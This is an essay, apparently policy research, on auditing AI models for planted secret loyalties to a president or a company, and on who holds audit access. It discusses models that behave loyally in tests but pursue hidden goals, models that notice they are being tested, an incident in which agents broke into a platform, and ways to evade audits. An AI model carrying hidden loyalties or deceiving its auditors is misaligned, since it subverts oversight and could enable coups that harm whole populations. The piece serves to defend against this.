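A ruler who wants a model that serves only him has to give it that particular goal. If developers cannot reliably control which goals a model acquires, the model may serve him in every test and then pursue something else once it controls his army. The difficulty of alignment could therefore stop him from getting a loyal model. This would protect everyone else poorly, because a failed attempt would leave the army under the control of a model whose goals nobody had chosen.

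The evidence so far suggests that planting a simple loyalty is fairly easy. But Lamerton and Roger's models only had to encourage certain users, and the researchers could check the result because they knew what they had planted. A ruler needs a capable model to act well for him in situations that neither he nor his developers have foreseen.

The hardest part of certifying loyalty is ruling out goals of the model's own. Auditors have no rival's name to swap into a test, no principal to impersonate and no conspirator who might confess. Buying from several suppliers may not help, since the same fault may arise in all their models. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten models in the earlier example share a tendency to acquire harmful goals that audits cannot detect. The chance that at least one model is disloyal then rises from 16% to about 24%, and most of the added risk is of all ten being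 disloyal.

Some people would use an AI without being sure it was loyal. Suppose a ruler cares only about staying in power, and a loyal AI would keep him there while a disloyal one would remove him. He should use the AI if it is more likely to be loyal than he is to stay in power without it. A ruler who is 95% secure would need to be more than 95% sure of the AI, but one who expects to be killed within a month, with a 5% chance of escape, would need to be only more than 5% sure. Ambition can also lead someone to accept a high risk of disloyalty. A chief executive who values ruling the world 20 times as much as his present life would use any AI that was more than 5% likely to be loyal, and he might ignore the harm to everyone else if he lost.

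For such people, an audit can matter without certifying anything. Suppose a ruler is 60% sure that his AI is loyal and wants to be 80% sure before he hands over the army. If an audit that catches 70% of disloyal models and wrongly flags 10% of loyal ones found nothing, his confidence would rise to 82%, and he would hand over the army despite an 18% chance that the AI was disloyal. If the audit raised an alarm, his confidence would fall to 18%, and only a desperate ruler would continue.

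## How the answer depends on who holds audit access

An audit of an army's robots may find that they would obey the president even if he lost an election and refused to leave. Parliament can disarm the robots if it learns this in time, but if only the president learns it, he knows he can count on them. The same finding can help someone prevent a coup or stage one, depending on who gets it and what they can do about it.

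### Four parts of access

Access to an audit has four parts:

- knowing the methods, such as how to compare a model's treatment of two politicians
- examining the model, which may mean anything from reading its answers to studying its weights and training records
- seeing the results
- having the power to act on them, for instance by withdrawing the model or prosecuting whoever tampered with it

Different people often hold different parts of audit access. Anyone can read how Lamerton and Roger questioned their models, but few people outside Anthropic can examine Claude's weights. In the blind auditing game, the only team that failed had neither the weights nor the training data. An audit's results may reach a newspaper that has no power to act on them but not a minister who does.

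Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because no number of clean answers can guarantee that a model has no fault, while studying its internals can provide some further evidence that it has none. They give the example of a model that might pander to conservatives and liberals in different ways. If a classifier could not tell from the internal activations which kind of user the model was talking to, that would be better evidence of equal treatment than many sample conversations.

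A similar test might show that the planning model has no hidden loyalty to an obscure colonel. If the model's activations don't distinguish him from other colonels, it can hardly be favouring him, unless it identifies him only by a password. The test cannot rule out loyalty to a president, because any useful model's activations will distinguish him from other people.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system, works on any kind of model and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, since a minimum may still be too little. But the paper also holds that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. That assumption is unsafe now that models so often consider whether they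 are being tested.

### The same audit in different hands

Suppose an army runs its robots on one company's model. Officially, the model obeys lawful orders from the chain of command, but one of the president's aides has had the company's engineers train it to obey the president personally, even after a court has ruled against him. A good audit would show that the robots would carry out an unlawful order from the president but refuse the same order from a general or the defence minister. That finding would alarm parliament, but it would also give the president near-proof that the robots are loyal to him.

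If the president alone controls access, his auditors can use the weights, the training records and his own voice. They are likely to find the loyalty, because he can tell them what to look for. He can then keep the report secret and publish only the true statement that his auditors found no foreign tampering. Casper and colleagues warn that poor audits can increase trust on false grounds and so prevent proper scrutiny. A selective summary of a good audit would have the same effect, and parliament might be worse off than without an audit. The president gains the most under this arrangement, although he still depends on his auditors' honesty.

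If the company alone has access, it can find the loyalty at least as easily, since its own engineers planted it. But it will probably keep quiet to protect its contract. The company then has some power over the president as well as over parliament, because it knows whether the robots in his army would also obey its chief executive, and he cannot check.

Outsiders who try to check such a company may have weaker AI than it does, as well as less access. Davidson and colleagues warn that secret loyalties could be very difficult to detect if an AI project has a significant technological advantage over the bodies that oversee it. In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers went to OpenAI to find out why its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had a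 total of six days on site and so much material that they handed a lot of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports often missed key details or were wrong and overconfident. The researchers were investigating an attack that everyone knew had happened, and it would be much harder to find a loyalty in six days if it had not yet affected an AI's behaviour.

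Now suppose that parliament, the courts and a foreign inspectorate each appoint their own auditors, and that each team has a 40% chance of finding the loyalty. If the chances are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one team finds it. If the president also had a one-in-four chance of bribing or frightening each team into silence, separately from the others, at least one finding would still be published 66% of the time. But if every report instead had to pass through a single office that blocked them all half the time, the figure would fall to 39%, slightly less than for one team that could publish freely. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a shared censor is more damaging than a fairly high chance of corruption in each team.

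Casper and colleagues describe the International Atomic Energy Agency as a possible template for such an inspectorate. It employs more than 300 experts from about 80 countries to inspect nuclear sites, and one president would find it hard to bribe or dismiss a body like that. They also mention that auditors could protect secrets by developing their tests on mock versions of a model and its data, then submitting the tests for somebody to run on the real ones. This is a poor choice for a loyalty audit if a suspect runs the tests, because he would see them before the auditors saw any results.

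Independent teams could also alarm the president into acting. If the robots are still in service when a team publishes its report, he learns that they would obey him and that he is about to lose them. A president who had been hesitating might then decide to use them immediately.

Finally, the company might publish the model's weights. Researchers anywhere could then test the model, as CrowdStrike did with DeepSeek-R1, and nobody could recall the copies or suppress every report. But the release would not normally include the training records, so outsiders might show that the model favours the president but not that anyone intended it. They would also need somebody inside the army to confirm that the robots ran the published version.

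Enemies would also study the published weights. A foreign intelligence service might work out how the robots recognise the president, then give them orders in his name. Most armies would refuse to publish for that reason, and it is a good one. Finding a fault also does not give anyone the power to fix it. CrowdStrike could publicise DeepSeek's insecure code but could not make DeepSeek change the model.

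### Inspectors inside AI companies

Until recently, outside evaluators of the leading models could rarely publish freely. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI let METR read the model's raw reasoning, which is unusually useful to an auditor, but its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

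Anthropic gave METR more freedom in October, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains. The company says it wants to be accountable to the public but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. So it lets evaluators see the information and report their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. Under the same terms, Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to these in public without revealing the redacted material.

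OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the agreements the company signed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, which investigates how models behave. The access is considerably narrower.

| Evaluator | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems | No customer data or privileged legal material, and normally no details of model architecture |
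| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly subvert their developers' intentions | OpenAI approves the staff it may talk to |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
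| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Lasts six weeks, and results about unreleased models stay private |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics complained that the agreements gave less. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements as a voluntary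 first step but agreed that they fell well short of the promise. He noted that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

For an audit of loyalty, the rules about talking to staff may matter more than the missing messages. An engineer who suspects that the chief executive has tampered with a model might well be an auditor's best source. But if someone OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. That helps protect against a company that wants to hide an embarrassing test result, but it would not reassure the engineer. Anthropic's rules are better on this point. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent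 chez Anthropic* reports that the company encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague.

Neither company has said that it asked its evaluators to find out whether a model secretly serves a particular person. Apollo's assignment comes closest. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions". That would cover a model that secretly served a foreign spy. But if OpenAI's own chief executive had ordered that the model be made loyal to him, it would arguably be doing what its developer intended. Transluce will review tests meant to capture behaviours such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Those tests might detect that a secretly loyal model was lying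 without establishing whom it was lying for.

METR's broader access at Anthropic might allow such a search, but customer data is off limits. If an army were the customer, that data would presumably include the robots' orders and how the robots responded. METR could examine the model before Anthropic delivered it, but after that it would have to rely on the army's account of how the model behaved.

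The evaluators' independence is also questionable because the companies choose them. Clubic reports that Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it, and that METR's team keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1, a set of independence rules from an association called the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman complains that the rules do not cover pending job offers and cannot stop a company from using the promise of future access to influence an evaluator. His tone is polemical, but the second complaint is hard to answer, because an evaluator who needs a company's permission to work next year has a reason to be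 lenient this year. If the client were a president who controlled the army, the evaluator might risk personal harm as well as the loss of a contract.

### A public authority that can act

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change. If METR found that Claude secretly served somebody, it could publish the finding and hope that Anthropic, its customers or a government acted on it.

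The European Commission can do more, because since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The same body can therefore examine a model, see the results and act on them. It also does not work for any national president, so none of them can simply order it to stop.

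It is less clear how good its examinations will be. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for these models calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means, so Charnock and colleagues propose a classification of types of access to make the requirement more specific. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* introduces a report on a workshop about what qualifications evaluators should have and how independent they should be. For loyalty audits, appropriate access ought to include training records, which have been the most useful evidence so far.

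The Commission's powers also do not cover the most important case here, because the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission could examine the commercial model on which a supplier had based the president's robots, but that model would not contain a loyalty acquired during later military training.

### What wider access cannot fix

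If researchers publish every method they have for finding secret loyalties, both parliament's auditors and the president's can read them, but the methods are useful only to auditors who have a model to test. If the president has the weights and parliament does not, publication helps him check his robots' loyalty and gives parliament little more than a description of how he checks it. If both can examine the model, parliament probably gains more, because a president with his own laboratories might have developed the methods anyway. So publishing methods helps outsiders expose secret loyalties mainly when they can also examine the models, and the people who publish the methods usually have no say in who gets access.

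A president whose government builds the model or buys the weights outright does not need anyone's permission for access. Rules like Anthropic's restrict what a company may do to its evaluators, so they do not bind him. A supplier could give outsiders some leverage over him by keeping the weights and requiring independent audits in the contract, which would work best while he had no other supplier. He could still take the weights by force or by emergency decree, if his courts let him.

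If the robots' loyalty to the president is open, parliament has nothing to expose, and an audit mostly helps him. Everyone else would be protected by somebody who can refuse him: a legislature that withholds the money, a court whose orders the robots also follow, or a second officer who must agree before they move. Parliament could still use an audit to check a promised limit. If the president says that his robots obey him only within the law, auditors can order them to arrest the judges and see whether they refuse.

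Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards while seizing power, but they think safeguards are still worth having. He could not remove some of them alone, such as government oversight or terms of service that the supplier enforces by technical means. Others would be harder to remove if they imposed little burden and people understood why they were there. And he might never think seriously about a coup unless an easy opportunity appeared. These reasons are persuasive for a democracy with a working parliament, but a dictator who already appoints the judges and the auditors has few such obstacles to remove. Davidson and colleagues wrote their recommendations for democracies, though they say many of the principles apply more widely.

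An audit can fail even when the auditors have full access, because their tools are poor or they never think to test for loyalty to the right person.

### Rules that would favour exposure

The third failing is the easiest to correct, by adding the country's own leader to the list of suspects. Banerjee and Aarne list four kinds of attacker who might tamper with a model: nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. They do not include the leader of the auditors' own country. They also want intelligence agencies to test AI companies' defences, and in most countries those agencies answer to that leader. The omission is understandable because they aim to protect a government from its enemies, but an audit based on their list could clear a model whose only hidden loyalty was to the leader.

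Adding his name would cost only $10,000 at the earlier assumptions of 100 circumstances, 20 trials each and $5 a trial. For the usual comparisons, the auditors could use the names of his predecessor and the leader of the opposition, with orders that a sound model would refuse from any president. They should also include a case in which he has lost an election and his successor has taken office, to see whether the robots are loyal to him or to whoever is president.

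The auditors then need a standard to judge the answers by. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers write rules against helping with coups into their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave, and let several independent groups test whether the model complies. Suppose the public specification says that the robots must refuse unlawful orders from anyone, including the president. An auditor who sees them obey one has found a violation, and the supplier has to explain it. If the specification is secret or doesn't mention unlawful orders, the president can reply that the robots are working as intended. He could also have the public specification rewritten to put his orders first. The audit would then find no violation, but he would have had to reveal his intention while people could still object.

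Publishing audit results makes them much harder to suppress, and people outside the government may spot mistakes in them. But the president can read the report too. If it finds that the robots would obey an unlawful order from him, and they stay in service, he has learned what he wanted to know without needing auditors of his own.

Suspending a model before publishing its audit results could solve much of this problem. The law could require the army to suspend any model that fails the test, and require the auditors to publish their report within, say, two weeks of the suspension, even if the government objects. The president would then learn that the robots would have obeyed him only after he had lost the use of them. If the model passes, he would learn that the robots would refuse him, which wouldn't help him stage a coup and might deter him from attempting one. The fixed deadline would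 prevent the people who ordered the suspension from keeping the reason secret.

An army that follows this rule and suspends its robots during a war may lose the war. A false alarm would have the same effect as a real one, so a hostile state might try to cause one. To reduce these risks, the law could allow human officers to command the robots one at a time during a suspension, or require a second team to confirm the finding within a few days, but either option would give a plotter a little more time or a few more machines.

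The president would also have a strong motive to get round the rule by controlling whoever orders the suspension. If that is his defence minister, he can dismiss the minister and keep the robots. Davidson and colleagues want governments to build technical expertise in the legislature as well as in the executive, and parliament would need it here. Its own experts would have to be able to read the evidence, and the robots would have to stop when parliament told them to. The auditors should also test whether the robots obey parliament's order when the president tells them to ignore it.
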